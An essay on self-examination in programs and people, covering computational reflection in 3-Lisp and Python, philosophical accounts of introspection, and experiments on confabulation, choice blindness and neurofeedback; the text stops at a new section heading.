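Maes, in *Computational reflection*, generalised the idea later in the 1980s to languages quite unlike Lisp. She starts with systems that represent something in the world. A program that steers a robot arm stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes to match, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves there. The program and the arm are causally connected. A reflective system, on her definition, is a computational system that reasons about itself in a causally connected way, so the system takes the place of the arm. (By then Smith wanted to reserve "reflection" for systems that can also consider their own place in the world.)

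Maes concludes that a reflective system always has an accurate representation of aspects of itself, and that its behaviour always complies with that representation. This is easy to guarantee in languages like 3-Lisp, because the structures that a program inspects when it reasons about itself are the same ones that run it, so there is no second copy to fall out of date.

Python's table of names is a modern example. Suppose the delivery robot's battery rule were a Python function:

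```
def must_dock(charge, threshold=0.20):
    return charge < threshold

def cautious(charge, threshold=0.30):
    return charge < threshold

print(must_dock(0.25))                          # False
names = globals()
setting = names["must_dock"].__defaults__[0]    # 0.2
if setting < 0.30:
    names["must_dock"] = cautious
print(must_dock(0.25))                          # True
```

At first, the robot does not need to dock at 25 percent charge. The program then looks up its own function in the table, reads the threshold stored in it, finds it too low and makes the name `must_dock` refer to a different function. Now the robot does need to dock at 25 percent. The change takes effect because Python consults this table whenever the program uses the name. Inside a function, `locals()` returns a similar table, but it is only a copy, so writing a new value into it doesn't change the variable.

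The line that begins with `setting` does the reading, and the assignment under the `if` makes the change. Some languages have separate names for these two abilities. Valitutti and Trautteur explain that in languages such as Java, "introspection" lets a running program examine the type or properties of an object, while "reflection" also lets it manipulate objects and functions. As with the delivery robot, the program could read without changing anything, or change something without reading first.

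Changing `must_dock`, unlike reading it, creates a mismatch between the definition on disk and the one in use. Maes warns that reflection makes a system's workings more explicit to the system but less clear to its programmers and users.

A system with a causally connected representation of itself can examine itself, but it also has to consult that representation to do so. A 3-Lisp program can run from start to finish without calling any reflective procedures. In SOAR, a rule-based system that Maes also discusses, the interpreter uses rules about its own reasoning whenever the ordinary rules reach an impasse, for instance because several apply at once.

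### Has the system found anything out?

If a system inspects the very thing that runs it, the inspection cannot give the wrong answer, so it may seem odd to call the result a finding. A doctor's diagnosis could have been wrong, but the Python program's report of its own threshold could hardly be.

Maes can reply that the guarantee is only that the representation matches the system, whatever the representation contains. The engineers who wrote the delivery robot's program could be sure that reading the threshold would give the right value, but after the technician's visit they could not have said what that value was. Smith can add that reflection makes explicit what was implicit. Before the program reads the threshold, the threshold controls when the robot docks, but no other part of the program can use it. Afterwards the program can compare it with 0.30 and act on the result.

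The guarantee also doesn't cover the conclusions a system draws. Maes quotes a rule from MYCIN, a medical expert system: if it is not known whether any factors interfere with the patient's bleeding, conclude that there are none. The condition is about the program's own knowledge, which the program can check without error. But if it checked before trying its other rules, it would draw a premature conclusion even though "not known" was correct. The interpreter therefore contains special code that delays such rules until the others have failed.

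In another of her examples, a Lisp program searches upwards through a network of linked items and runs out of stack. Either the user has accidentally linked the items in a circle, or the network is very large. A handler then follows the links and records each item it passes. If it reaches the same item twice, it stops the search and reports the circle. If it reaches the top, it lets the search continue with a larger stack. The stack-overflow signal is consistent with both explanations, so the handler has to check which is right.

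The objection is right that a single reading achieves little, but the reading still varies with the threshold, and self-examination requires only that. Accuracy would be harder to achieve in the designs that Maes calls declarative. In these, the system holds statements about itself that are separate from the code that runs it, such as a statement that its reasoning must stay within a time limit. The interpreter has to find ways to make these statements true. Maes regarded it as an open question how far anyone could build such systems, so for them, her claim that the self-representation is always accurate is a requirement that the designer still has to meet.

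### What the account leaves out

A 3-Lisp program can inspect how it adds two numbers, but it will find little explanation of addition. The processor program handles `(+ 2 3)` by working out what `+`, `2` and `3` stand for and then adding. Smith says that a theory "absorbs" a feature when it explains the feature by using that same feature, and 3-Lisp's account of itself absorbs addition. Des Rivières lists things the account leaves out entirely, including error handling, input and output, and garbage collection, which recovers memory that a program no longer needs. The account also leaves out the chip. A critic can fairly object that such a system examines only the parts of itself that its designers chose to describe.

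Smith and Maes both hold that all self-knowledge depends on how the self is described. Smith holds that people can reflect on themselves only in the terms of some theory, and that stepping back never gives them a wholly objective viewpoint. Two people can interrupt a conversation to settle what a contentious word means, but they have to use other words to do it. Maes compares three accounts of the same Lisp interpreter. The first treats it as a single block, so a program can add steps before and after it but cannot alter its insides. The second spells out how the interpreter treats each type of expression, which lets a program change how functions look up names, but it no longer mentions the continuation. The third describes registers and memory addresses, which helps in analysing speed and memory use but obscures how the interpreter calls itself. Descriptions closer to the hardware reveal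 some facts and hide others, so the lowest level is not necessarily the most revealing.

A designer can include more. Smith suggests a dialect in which the whole collection of program and data structures is accessible to a reflective procedure. But Maes adds that there must always be a kernel that the system can neither make explicit nor modify, because a system can change itself only so far and still run. These replies defend the criterion by limiting what it establishes. A system that meets it has examined part of itself, such as its environment or its continuation, but not necessarily the whole.

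The objection has more force against the tower. A 3-Lisp program that inspects the levels above it finds a 3-Lisp processor at level 1 and another at level 2. With the faster method, neither was running until the program inspected it. The machine constructed the state that level 1 would have had, using a 50-line program that appears nowhere in the tower. The system's account of how it works could therefore be called fictitious. Smith's best reply is that the machine builds the environment and continuation from its actual state at that moment, so a different state would have produced different ones, and any changes to them take effect. The account is accurate about what the names stand for and what remains to be done, but it does not record which processor did the work.

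The levels do end on a physical machine. Des Rivières gives the example of a program in BASIC, an early language for beginners. A machine-language program runs the BASIC program, and microcode, the processor chip's most basic instructions, runs the machine-language program. In a note, he asks but does not answer whether the vocabulary of processors and levels can also describe what makes the microcode run, or whether the next level down is a different kind of thing.

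## How does examining one's structure differ from reflecting on one's reasoning?

A 3-Lisp program can find out what its names stand for and what remains to be done with a result, but neither shows whether the result is right. People easily confuse this kind of inspection with checking the result, because "examining my own thinking" can mean either.

Suppose Ruth, a manager, trusts her first impressions of job applicants too much. She might learn this from brain scans taken during practice interviews, which show that the signal that best predicts her verdict settles within two minutes and hardly changes afterwards. She might also learn it from her own files, if she noted a score five minutes into each interview and can compare it with how the person did a year later. Or she might never learn it but still correct one mistaken impression. For example, she thinks today's applicant is evasive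 because he keeps looking away, then notices that he is facing low sun through a window and drops the idea.

| | Brain scan | Record of past errors | Rejecting one impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A process in her brain | A pattern in her past judgments | Her grounds for thinking this applicant evasive |
| Vocabulary | Signals, regions, timing | Scores, frequencies, errors | Evidence, reasons, conclusions |
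| Standard of success | A true description of the process | A true generalisation about her judgments | A conclusion that the evidence supports |
| How change follows | Someone alters a cause, for instance with a drug | She changes her routine, or gives later impressions less weight | She changes her mind |

The scan is a clear case of examining structure, and dropping the impression is a clear case of reflecting on reasoning. Success in one does not guarantee success in the other. Even if the scan is accurate, the applicant could still be evasive, since a hasty process sometimes gets things right. It could also be reasonable for Ruth to drop the impression even if the applicant turns out to be a liar, since a justified conclusion can be false.

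Modifying one's structure also changes beliefs differently than reflecting on one's reasoning does. A drug that slowed the early signal might rid Ruth of the idea that the applicant was evasive, but it would have removed a correct impression just as easily. When she notices the sun, she sees that he had another reason to look away, and this mostly changes her mind without her having to find the belief in her head and remove it. Sometimes a bad impression lingers after she has rejected it, and then she may start to treat it as a cause to manage, for example by asking a colleague to do the scoring.

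Studying the files is partly an examination of structure and partly reflection on reasoning. Calling one of Ruth's scores an error means applying a standard, as the delivery robot did when it judged its plan hasty. The files can also give her a reason to revise a judgment. If her early scores have predicted nothing for years, she should give today's less weight. Reflection is less likely to lead to findings about structure. Ruth could drop twenty impressions in a row, each for a good reason, and not notice that she had formed all of them in the first two minutes.

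### Is knowing one's own mind a matter of inspection?

Other people could read the scan and the files as well as Ruth can. But she also seems to know, without either, that she thinks the applicant is evasive, and philosophers disagree about how she knows this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a condition that helps sort their accounts. A person detects a mental state only if she already has it and it causes her judgment about it. Someone who judges "I am thinking of a banana" can't be wrong, but she hasn't detected the thought, because it is part of her judgment.

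David Armstrong held that we detect our mental states by a "self-scanning process in the brain". On his view, a pain and the awareness of it are separate states. The scanning is usually automatic and involves no inference, like feeling pressure on one's back. Critics point out that introspection has no organ like the eye, but Armstrong noted that our sense of where our limbs are has none either.

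Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich explain how people know their own beliefs in almost computational terms. The mind keeps its beliefs in one store and its desires in another. A monitoring mechanism copies a belief, puts "I believe that" in front of it, and stores the result as a new belief. Alvin Goldman objects that the stores are only a metaphor for the different roles that beliefs and desires play. To tell a belief from a desire, the mechanism would have to detect a state's typical causes and effects, which seems too much for a simple copier. The account also leaves unclear how we know how strongly we believe something.

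On both accounts, self-knowledge is inspection, but Ruth inspects a state, her present belief about the applicant. Philosophers generally agree that we cannot introspect the process by which we pick out the sounds of speech, and the process that produced Ruth's belief might be just as hidden from her.

David Rosenthal also posits a second state directed at the first, but in his theory it is a thought. A mental state is conscious when the person thinks she is in that state and the thought doesn't seem to her to rest on inference. The thought is a second-order representation because it represents the first state as a mental state. It is not usually conscious itself. It becomes conscious when the person has a further thought about it, and Rosenthal calls only that less common case "introspection". His theory requires only that the higher-order thought occur, not that anything inspect the first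 state, so Ruth's thought that she is calm might come more from her expectations than from her condition.

Gareth Evans argued that we ordinarily find out what we believe by thinking about the world, not by looking inward. He observed that if someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider the same things as I would if asked whether there will be one. This is called the transparency view because we seem to look straight through the belief to what it is about. Alex Byrne turns the observation into a rule: if P, believe that you believe that P. He compares it with the rule that if the doorbell rings, one should believe that someone is at the door.

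Byrne's rule works because Ruth can apply it only to what she already believes. It looks like a poor inference, since the fact that a man is evasive is no evidence about her mind, but her conclusion "I believe he is evasive" is true even if he isn't. Inferring from a doorbell that someone is at the door is less secure, because a short circuit can ring the bell when nobody is there. Thomasson (2003), in *Introspection and phenomenological method*, finds a related model in Edmund Husserl's work, in which self-knowledge starts from knowledge of the outside world and transforms it.

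On the transparency view, we know our own minds without inspecting them. Ruth never attended to the thing her answer describes, but her answer still varies with it, just as the delivery robot's reading varies with its threshold. The view fits belief best. For sensory experience, critics have pointed to blurred vision and the small lights people see when they press on their eyes, where we seem able to attend to the experience itself.

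Richard Moran contrasts two stances a person can take towards her own beliefs. In the theoretical stance, she treats what she believes as a fact to discover, using evidence that anyone could use. In the deliberative stance, she decides what to believe by considering the subject itself. Suppose Ruth finds from her files that she always marks down applicants from one school. She may conclude that she believes they are lazy, though she sees no reason to think so. She would then know about her belief the way she might know about a colleague's, and she could not sincerely say "they are lazy".

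Moran thinks this is unusual, and that we normally know our beliefs, desires and intentions by making up our minds. Victoria McGeer, who has a similar view, compares the way a driver knows where the car is going with the way a passenger knows. The driver can make it go where she says. Making up one's mind isn't inspection, and Ruth can't use it to find out what she believed before she began to deliberate. Once she has taken the sun into account, the belief she reports is a new one. Deliberation also wouldn't reveal her attitude to the school, which persists without her consent.

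In 1990, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens proposed a two-level framework for how people regulate their own learning and memory. The object level is the process being regulated, such as a student memorising French words. The meta-level contains a model of that process. In monitoring, information from the object level updates the model, so the student judges that she knows *fenêtre* but not *feuille*. In control, the meta-level acts on the object level, so she goes back to *feuille* or stops for the night.

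Monitoring and control together resemble Smith's two-way causal connection, except that the model may be wrong. Monitoring is a fallible form of inspection, since the student can feel sure of a word that she will have forgotten by morning. Neither process in itself involves justification. If the student stops studying a word because it feels familiar, she is regulating her learning. She would be reflecting on her reasoning if she also asked whether that feeling is good evidence that she knows the word.

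The accounts conflict only if each is meant to explain all self-knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it implausible that any of them does. For example, we can't retrace a train of thought from a moment ago by making up our minds or by attending to the world, because the thoughts are over. Retracing them seems to require some kind of tracking. Eric Schwitzgebel goes further and doubts that introspection is a single faculty, any more than people have a special faculty for taking in posters at a conference. If people can arrive at correct reports in several ways, a correct report of a belief is weak evidence that the person inspected it.

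### Examining oneself without knowing it

A system can also examine its own structure without representing that structure as its own. Suppose head office wants every program on the delivery robot to use a battery threshold of 0.30, and an engineer writes this repair program:

```
from pathlib import Path
for path in Path(".").glob("*.py"):
    text = path.read_text()
    path.write_text(text.replace("0.20", "0.30"))
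```

The script opens each Python file in the current folder and replaces 0.20 with 0.30. If the engineer has saved the script in that folder, it also opens its own file and replaces the "0.20" in the last line. This doesn't affect the current run, because Python read the whole script before starting. But the copy on disk now replaces 0.30 with 0.30, so the next run will change nothing.

The program has examined its own structure, since its edit would have been different if its text had been different. But none of its code distinguishes its own file from the others. The engineer could add a line that skips a file called `fix.py`, but that would fail if someone renamed the program. A better solution is to skip the file that Python calls `__file__`. That name works rather like the English word "I", since it refers to a different file in each program that uses it.

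The philosopher John Perry made the corresponding point about people with a story retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017). He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He already knew that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He could also have believed that the oldest philosopher in the shop was making a mess and still not have checked his cart, even though he was the oldest, because he thought that Quine, an older philosopher, was at the deli counter. For any name or description, he could have failed to realise that it applied to him. He stopped only when he came to think "I am making a mess". On Perry's view, the same fact makes both "I am making a mess" and "Perry is making a mess" true, but only the first thought explains why he stopped.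 He did not conclude that there are special first-person facts.

David Lewis imagined two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One throws down manna from the tallest mountain, and the other throws down thunderbolts from the coldest. Neither knows which god he is. Because what they lack can't be a true proposition, Lewis concluded that believing something means ascribing a property to oneself. *Self Representation* (Reinhart, 1990) mentions a case based on Perry's work, in which an amnesiac in the Stanford library could in principle know every truth without knowing which truths concern him. So even a complete self-description may be of no use to the system it describes. The delivery robot could store plans and logs for every robot in the building and still be unable to tell which are its own when its wheel squeaks.

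Cappelen and Dever object that such cases reveal nothing special about "I", because explanations of action in general depend on how a person thinks of a thing. A guard ordered to stop Mr Smith may let the man in the grey coat through without realising that he is Mr Smith. *Selfhood as Self-Representation* disagrees, arguing that each of us has a special first-person device for making explicit that several thoughts concern the same individual. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, emphasise instead the motivating role that a representation must have to count as a self-representation.

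Whoever is right about "I", the repair program, like the guard, lacks a link between two representations of one thing. For the program, these are the file it is reading and the program that is running. Simple reflection on reasoning may not need this link to oneself. When Ruth notices the sun, she is thinking about the applicant and the window, and she changes her mind without any further step. She needs the link when she turns to the files, because a report that Manager 7's early scores are worthless will make no difference to her unless she realises that she is Manager 7.

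### Reflection on one's place in the world

As Maes summarises Smith's view in *Varieties of Self-Reference* (1986), a system that merely represents and acts on itself is introspective. It is reflective only if it also represents itself in relation to the world around it. By this standard, the delivery robot introspects when it reads its threshold. It would reflect if it considered whether its map still matched the building after builders moved a wall.

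Smith's reason is that what a representation means to a system depends partly on circumstances the representation leaves out. The robot might store "corridor clear", which is about this corridor, now, as this robot sees it. Another robot could use the information tomorrow only if someone filled in the place, the time and the observer. A reflective system in Smith's sense can fill in such details for its own thoughts. Maes commented in the late 1980s that nobody had yet built one. The computer scientist Perlis similarly holds that, to correct its own mistakes, an agent must be able to see its model of the world as part of itself and the actual world as possibly different.

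In his much later book *Computational Reflections*, Smith compares reflection with everyday self-knowledge, such as insight into one's motives or a dispassionate view of one's effect on other people. He complains that philosophers mostly discuss the relation between being in a mental state, such as pain, and knowing that one is in it. He also wants a system to represent itself with the same resources it uses for everything else, so that it can understand itself as part of the world.

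Ruth's files fit this description well. They show her as one of several judges of applicants, with scores that may or may not match how people turn out. But Smith's broad sense combines two tasks that a system can succeed or fail at separately. To find out whether its map is accurate, the robot needs to read the map in its memory correctly and have some way to compare it with the walls.

### Are they the same activity under two descriptions?

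One objection is that the four-point comparison describes one activity in two vocabularies. Ruth's reasoning about the applicant presumably takes place in her brain. If reasoning is a physical process, then someone who reflects on it is already examining a physical process, just as someone who boils water is heating H₂O even if she knows no chemistry.

One answer is that knowing something under one description doesn't mean knowing it under another. Oedipus knew the prophecy that the son of Laius and Jocasta would kill Laius, but he didn't know it was about him. By itself this answer is weak. Anyone who followed Laius's son around Thebes was following Oedipus, even if they didn't know it, and Ruth could likewise be examining her brain without realising it when she reflects on her reasoning.

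Evans's observation supports a better answer. In the simplest cases, Ruth is thinking about the sun or the applicant, not about the physical process that is her thinking. This answer doesn't cover the occasions when she reviews the steps in her own reasoning, as in "I only thought so because he looked away". On those occasions, the objector may well be right that she is thinking about a process in her brain.

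Examining one's structure and reflecting on one's reasoning still differ in the standards that apply. Smith argues that any system that represents things operates through the local physical properties of its parts, but the norms for judging it concern things those parts may be unable to reach. A robot's map is right or wrong depending on the building, so one could describe every bit in the robot's memory and still not know whether a wall is where the map puts it. A faulty calculator that gives 6 for 2 + 3 obeys the laws of physics just as a working one does. To call its answer wrong, we have to read the marks on its display as numerals and compare them with the correct sum. Smith adds that even the division of a computer's memory into program and data is an interpretation that the bit patterns do not settle.

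The objector could extend the physical description to include the building, so that it contains everything that makes the map accurate. Some philosophers would say the same about justification, because they hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and reliability depends on how often the process gets things right. If they are correct, Ruth's files bear directly on whether her impressions are justified. But most of what the objector has added lies outside the robot and Ruth. So the reply weakens the contrast between physical facts and reasons, but it doesn't show that a system can assess its reasoning by examining only its own structure.

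### Churchland on introspecting the brain

If Paul Churchland is right, even the difference in vocabulary is temporary. In a 1985 paper he argued that trained people could introspect their brain states directly. An untrained listener hears a chord as a single sound, whereas a musician hears the notes in it and can name the chord without working it out. What people can tell directly depends on the concepts they have practised using, and Churchland thought this applied to introspection too. If mental states are brain states, a person who reports a pain is already responding to a state of her brain, but with a crude concept. Someone who had mastered a mature neuroscience could use better concepts, and might report the level of dopamine in one part of her brain, or how fast the cells in some pathway were firing, as directly as the musician names the chord.

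Jerry Fodor disputed the claim that theory shapes perception so deeply. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to people who have measured them. Introspection might be just as resistant to what a person learns. But training does change what a musician can hear, so the illusion shows only that learning a fact is not always enough to change perception.

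A more serious difficulty is that the information may not be available to introspection at all. The musician's ears were already responding to the separate notes before she had names for them. People can tell when they have drunk too much coffee, as Smith notes, but they have no direct introspective access to the physical configurations of their brains. If two rates of firing have the same effect on whatever process underlies introspection, no new vocabulary will help a person tell them apart. Churchland's proposal is therefore partly an empirical guess, which could be right about some brain states and wrong about others. Introspection may also change what it examines, whereas listening closely to a chord does not change the notes. Christopher Hill argues that attention can amplify an experience, enrich it, or even create it.

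People can seem to be examining their own structure when they have only relabelled an experience. Suppose someone learns to say "my C-fibres are firing" (C-fibres are nerve fibres that carry pain signals) where she used to say "it hurts". Laboratory research established the link between the fibres and pain. If a surgeon replaced the fibres with wires that caused the same pain, she would go on saying it. Her report varies with the pain and not with the fibres, so it doesn't show that she has examined them. A musician who names a chord does better, since she would name a different chord if one note changed.

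Even complete success would not remove all of the difference between examining one's structure and reflecting on one's reasoning. Ruth might become able to feel, during an interview, that the early signal had settled. She would then no longer need the scanner and would have a reason to be careful, but she would still have to work out whether the applicant was looking away from her or from the sun.

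### Designs in which the two coincide

In a formal proof, examining the structure and assessing the reasoning can be the same act. Logicians define the rules of inference by the form of the expressions, and Smith stresses that a mechanism must be able to respond to that form. Suppose a program has recorded three lines of its own reasoning:

```
1. if rain then wet
2. rain
3. wet
```

To check the last step, the program compares line 2 with the part of line 1 between "if" and "then", and line 3 with the part after "then". If both match, the program has correctly described the form of its own record and also established that line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. The check doesn't show that line 1 is true or that the program's rules are sound in general. Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own soundness.

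The frame-based systems that Maes discusses come close to this with ordinary information. In her example, a knowledge base holds the item "age of John", with the value 27. Slots attached to the item record that the system computed the value, that the value depends on John's year of birth and the current year, and that the system used it to decide whether John is an adult. Another slot requires the age to be between 0 and 100. When someone enters a new age, the interpreter checks that the item can be modified and that the new value has the right type and is within the limits. It then records who supplied the value, clears the list of items the old value depended on, and marks the conclusion about adulthood as undefined.

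When such a system reads the slot that lists what the age depends on, it examines part of its own memory and also finds its reasons for a belief. When it marks the conclusion about adulthood as undefined, it changes a stored value and also withdraws a conclusion that has lost its support. Examining structure and reflecting on reasoning coincide here because the designers stored the reasons as parts of the system. Ruth can't assume she has such a record, and experiments on human self-report suggest that people often misidentify what influenced them.

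Even here the overlap is incomplete. The slots contain the real grounds only if the interpreter keeps them up to date, and their tests are crude. If someone types 72 as the age of a 27-year-old man, the system accepts the number because it is of the right type and within the limits, and correctly records who supplied it.

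## What can people find out and change about their own workings?

People usually explain their judgments and choices without hesitation, even though they may have no stored record of their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. On this view, a woman who explains why she took a job is inferring a plausible cause, much as a friend would.

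### Mistaken reports of causes

In one study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When interviewers asked whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon". The researchers expected this pair to make the students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

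People can also get cause and effect the wrong way round. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version found his accent and appearance irritating, and said these had made them like him less. But his accent and appearance were the same in both versions, and his coldness had made them seem irritating.

Nisbett and Wilson's best evidence about where such explanations come from is that outsiders give similar ones. When they described the word-pair study to people who had not taken part, these people's guesses about which cues would work resembled the students' reports. Both the guesses and the reports were slightly negatively correlated with the cues' real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants and outsiders rely on the same general theories about what causes what. Such theories are often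 right, as when a driver says she stopped because the light changed, so a correct explanation does not show that the person observed the cause.

The studies have weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledged. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than the participants' reports. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. And if a cue raises the share of people who give an answer from 10 to 20 percent, about half of those who give it would have done so anyway. Some of the students who said "my mother uses Tide" may therefore have been right, but the researchers could not tell which ones.

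### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people in a mistake. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

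Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches at the time, or 13 percent. Counting detections reported in later interviews raised the figure to at most 26 percent. Participants did not notice more switches when the two faces looked less alike. Some explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had, so those features could not have been the reasons for the original choice. Other explanations fitted the original face instead. For example, one participant praised a woman's smile while looking at a photograph of a solemn woman.

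Raters found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between explanations that followed a switch and ordinary ones, when they did not know which were which. The paper raises the possibility that people routinely confabulate, or make up explanations without realising it. The similarity shows that confidence and detail are poor signs of a true report, but it doesn't show that the ordinary explanations were false.

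Some participants may have noticed the switch but said nothing. In December 2025, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues reported in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many people do this, although Petter Johansson had told the British Psychological Society's digest that the interviews afterwards had ruled it out. The team ran the test on a computer, with eight switches in 30 trials, and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. With colour photographs, 41 participants reported 56 percent of the switches at the time. After learning about the trick, they correctly identified more than 80 percent of the switches they had let pass, and their pupils had widened at these as well. Of the ten people who had reported nothing, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

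The results were less clear with black-and-white faces, which are closer to those in the 2005 experiment. The 23 participants later identified only 29 percent of the switches they had not reported. Their pupils still widened, which shows that their nervous systems responded to the mismatch, but they may not have been aware of it. The new findings suggest that earlier experiments overestimated how often people miss a switch. They are weaker evidence that the explanations can be trusted, since eight of the ten silent participants in the photograph experiment said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen.

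Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether people do better with help. They repeated the card trick with 30 students. After two of the three switched choices, the experimenter showed the student the wrong face and asked why they had chosen it. After the other, the experimenter handed the picture back face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. The experimenter asked the student to recall the moment the pictures appeared, then asked what they had looked at first, what happened next, and how they knew they had decided. The experimenter never asked why they had made the choice and suggested nothing about the faces. When students turned the picture over after the interview, they detected the switch much more often than they did without an interview.

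| Experiment | Noticed at the time | Noticed in all |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces | 13% | at most 26% |
| Petitmengin and colleagues, faces, no interview | 10% | 33% |
| Petitmengin and colleagues, faces, after interview | 32% | 80% |
| Grassi and colleagues, photographs | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces | 60% | 72% |

The last column includes switches that people identified only after the experiment.

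The interviewer in the 2013 study knew which cards the experimenter had switched, although the researchers checked the transcripts for hints about the faces. Spending half an hour recalling a face should also help anyone remember it. The result therefore shows that the students could recover which face they had chosen, but it doesn't test their accounts of how they chose. One student described keeping the first face in mind and laying it over the second like a tracing, and the researchers had no independent record to check this against.

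### Reports that stand up to checking

Reaction times can help check people's reports of their own thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Hamilton and Sanford in which people judged whether pairs of letters, such as MO or RP, were in alphabetical order, and then said how they had decided. When they said the answer had come automatically, they had answered quickly, however far apart the letters were. When they said they had run through part of the alphabet, their response times matched the length of the run they reported. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon reviewed many problem-solving studies and found that what people say while thinking aloud often fits their eye movements and response times. In all these studies, people were reporting thoughts they had just had and did not have to work out what had caused those thoughts.

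In both of Grassi's experiments, participants who had been surer of a choice were more likely to report a switch. More generally, people are often more confident when their answers are correct.

People can be more confident when they are right without monitoring their own thinking, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a critique of tests on language models. If someone has to say whether a faint light flashed on the left or the right, a brighter flash will make her both more accurate and more confident, even if she never examines her judgment. To find evidence of monitoring, researchers compare two kinds of explanation for her confidence. It may come from the same evidence as her answer, or from a further process that assesses the answer.

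### Carruthers, Schwitzgebel and the defenders of introspection

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that people confabulate attitudes as well as their causes. Suppose a shopper says she chose the rightmost stockings because she thought they were the softest. According to Carruthers, she is wrong both about why she chose them and about having judged them to be the softest. He concludes that we learn about our own beliefs by interpreting ourselves, as we interpret other people, and that we can introspect only experiences such as perceiving and imagining.

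He also relies on Michael Gazzaniga's work with patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Gazzaniga showed one patient's speaking hemisphere a chicken claw and the other hemisphere a snow scene. The patient's hands then picked out pictures of a chicken and a snow shovel. When Gazzaniga asked why, the patient said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it invented a reason for choosing the shovel.

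This is strong evidence that a person can sincerely report a motive he never had. The shopper may not have made the same kind of mistake. The position of the stockings might have led her to judge the rightmost pair the softest, in which case she knew her own judgment and was wrong only about its cause. Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought that people could know their present attitudes and sensations with near certainty.

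Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people are reliable even about their current experience. He argues that most people think they see a wide area clearly, but that their experience is clear only in a small, moving region one or two degrees across, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. Anyone who keeps their eyes on one word of a page will have trouble reading the words a few lines away. One could reply that a person can be unable to read a word without experiencing it as unclear. But people disagree about what their own peripheral vision is like, and there is no accepted measure of experience to settle who is right.

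Defenders of introspection can accept most of the experimental results, because they usually claim that people have special access to their present thoughts and sensations, and few extend this claim to causes. On this view, the shoppers' mistake about position was a failure of theorising that didn't involve introspection. This reply is reasonable, and the letter-order study supports it. But people often look inward to learn why they did something, and the reply doesn't defend introspection for that purpose.

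### What no one perceives

None of these reports describes the brain's physical structure. Even after a long interview, the students talked about eyes, mouths and comparisons between faces. They did not perceive their neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, or their synapses, the junctions between neurons.

People did not learn from introspection which organ they think with. Aristotle believed it was the heart. In 1906, Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal shared a Nobel Prize for their work on the nervous system, though they disagreed about whether neurons were separate cells or parts of a continuous network. Neither could answer the question by introspection. Scientists settled it with microscopes, and what people know about their own synapses comes from work of this kind.

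### Changing the brain with feedback

Instruments can also show people their brain activity as it happens. In biofeedback, people watch a reading of a bodily signal, such as heart rate, and learn to control it. Neurofeedback applies the same method to the brain. In 2011, Kazuhisa Shibata, Takeo Watanabe and colleagues used it to change how people saw stripes at a particular angle.

1. Recording: a scanner measured activity in the volunteers' visual areas, at the back of the brain.
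2. Decoding: a program had learned how each volunteer's brain responded to stripes at three angles. It now calculated how closely the current activity resembled the response to one of them, the target.
3. Feedback: the volunteer saw a green disc, which grew larger as the resemblance increased.
4. Learning: the volunteers tried to enlarge the disc by whatever mental means they liked, and earned more money for larger discs. Over several days, they got better at it.

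The volunteers saw no stripes during training, but afterwards they were better at recognising stripes at the target angle and no better at the other two angles. The other two angles are a good control, because general practice or extra effort should have helped with all three.

The volunteers knew they were trying to influence activity in the back of the brain, but they saw only the disc and did not know what it measured. When the researchers told them about the three angles and asked them to guess the target, they did no better than chance. They had changed part of their own visual system without knowing which part or in what way, and they relied on the scanner and the program to examine it.

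Neurofeedback has a weaker record as a treatment. In 2021, the Neurofeedback Collaborative Group published a trial with 144 children who had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Some received feedback based on the ratio of slow to fast waves in their own brain activity. The others had sessions that looked the same but used recordings made in advance. The families knew what the training was for but not which version their child was getting. After 38 sessions, both groups had improved considerably, but real feedback had no significant advantage then or 13 months after treatment. A 2025 analysis of 38 randomised trials by Samuel Westwood and colleagues also found little or no overall benefit for ADHD symptoms when raters probably did not know who had received the treatment.

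An older experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, shows why these trials need a placebo. Stuart Valins and Alice Ray played sounds to people who were afraid of snakes and told them the sounds were their own heartbeats. The beats sped up before an electric shock but stayed steady when a picture of a snake appeared. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds and believed they were just noise. The heartbeats were fake, so people's beliefs about their bodies changed their behaviour. When asked, the people who had believed the heartbeats were their own did not report being any less afraid of snakes.

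### Patients who turn up the current

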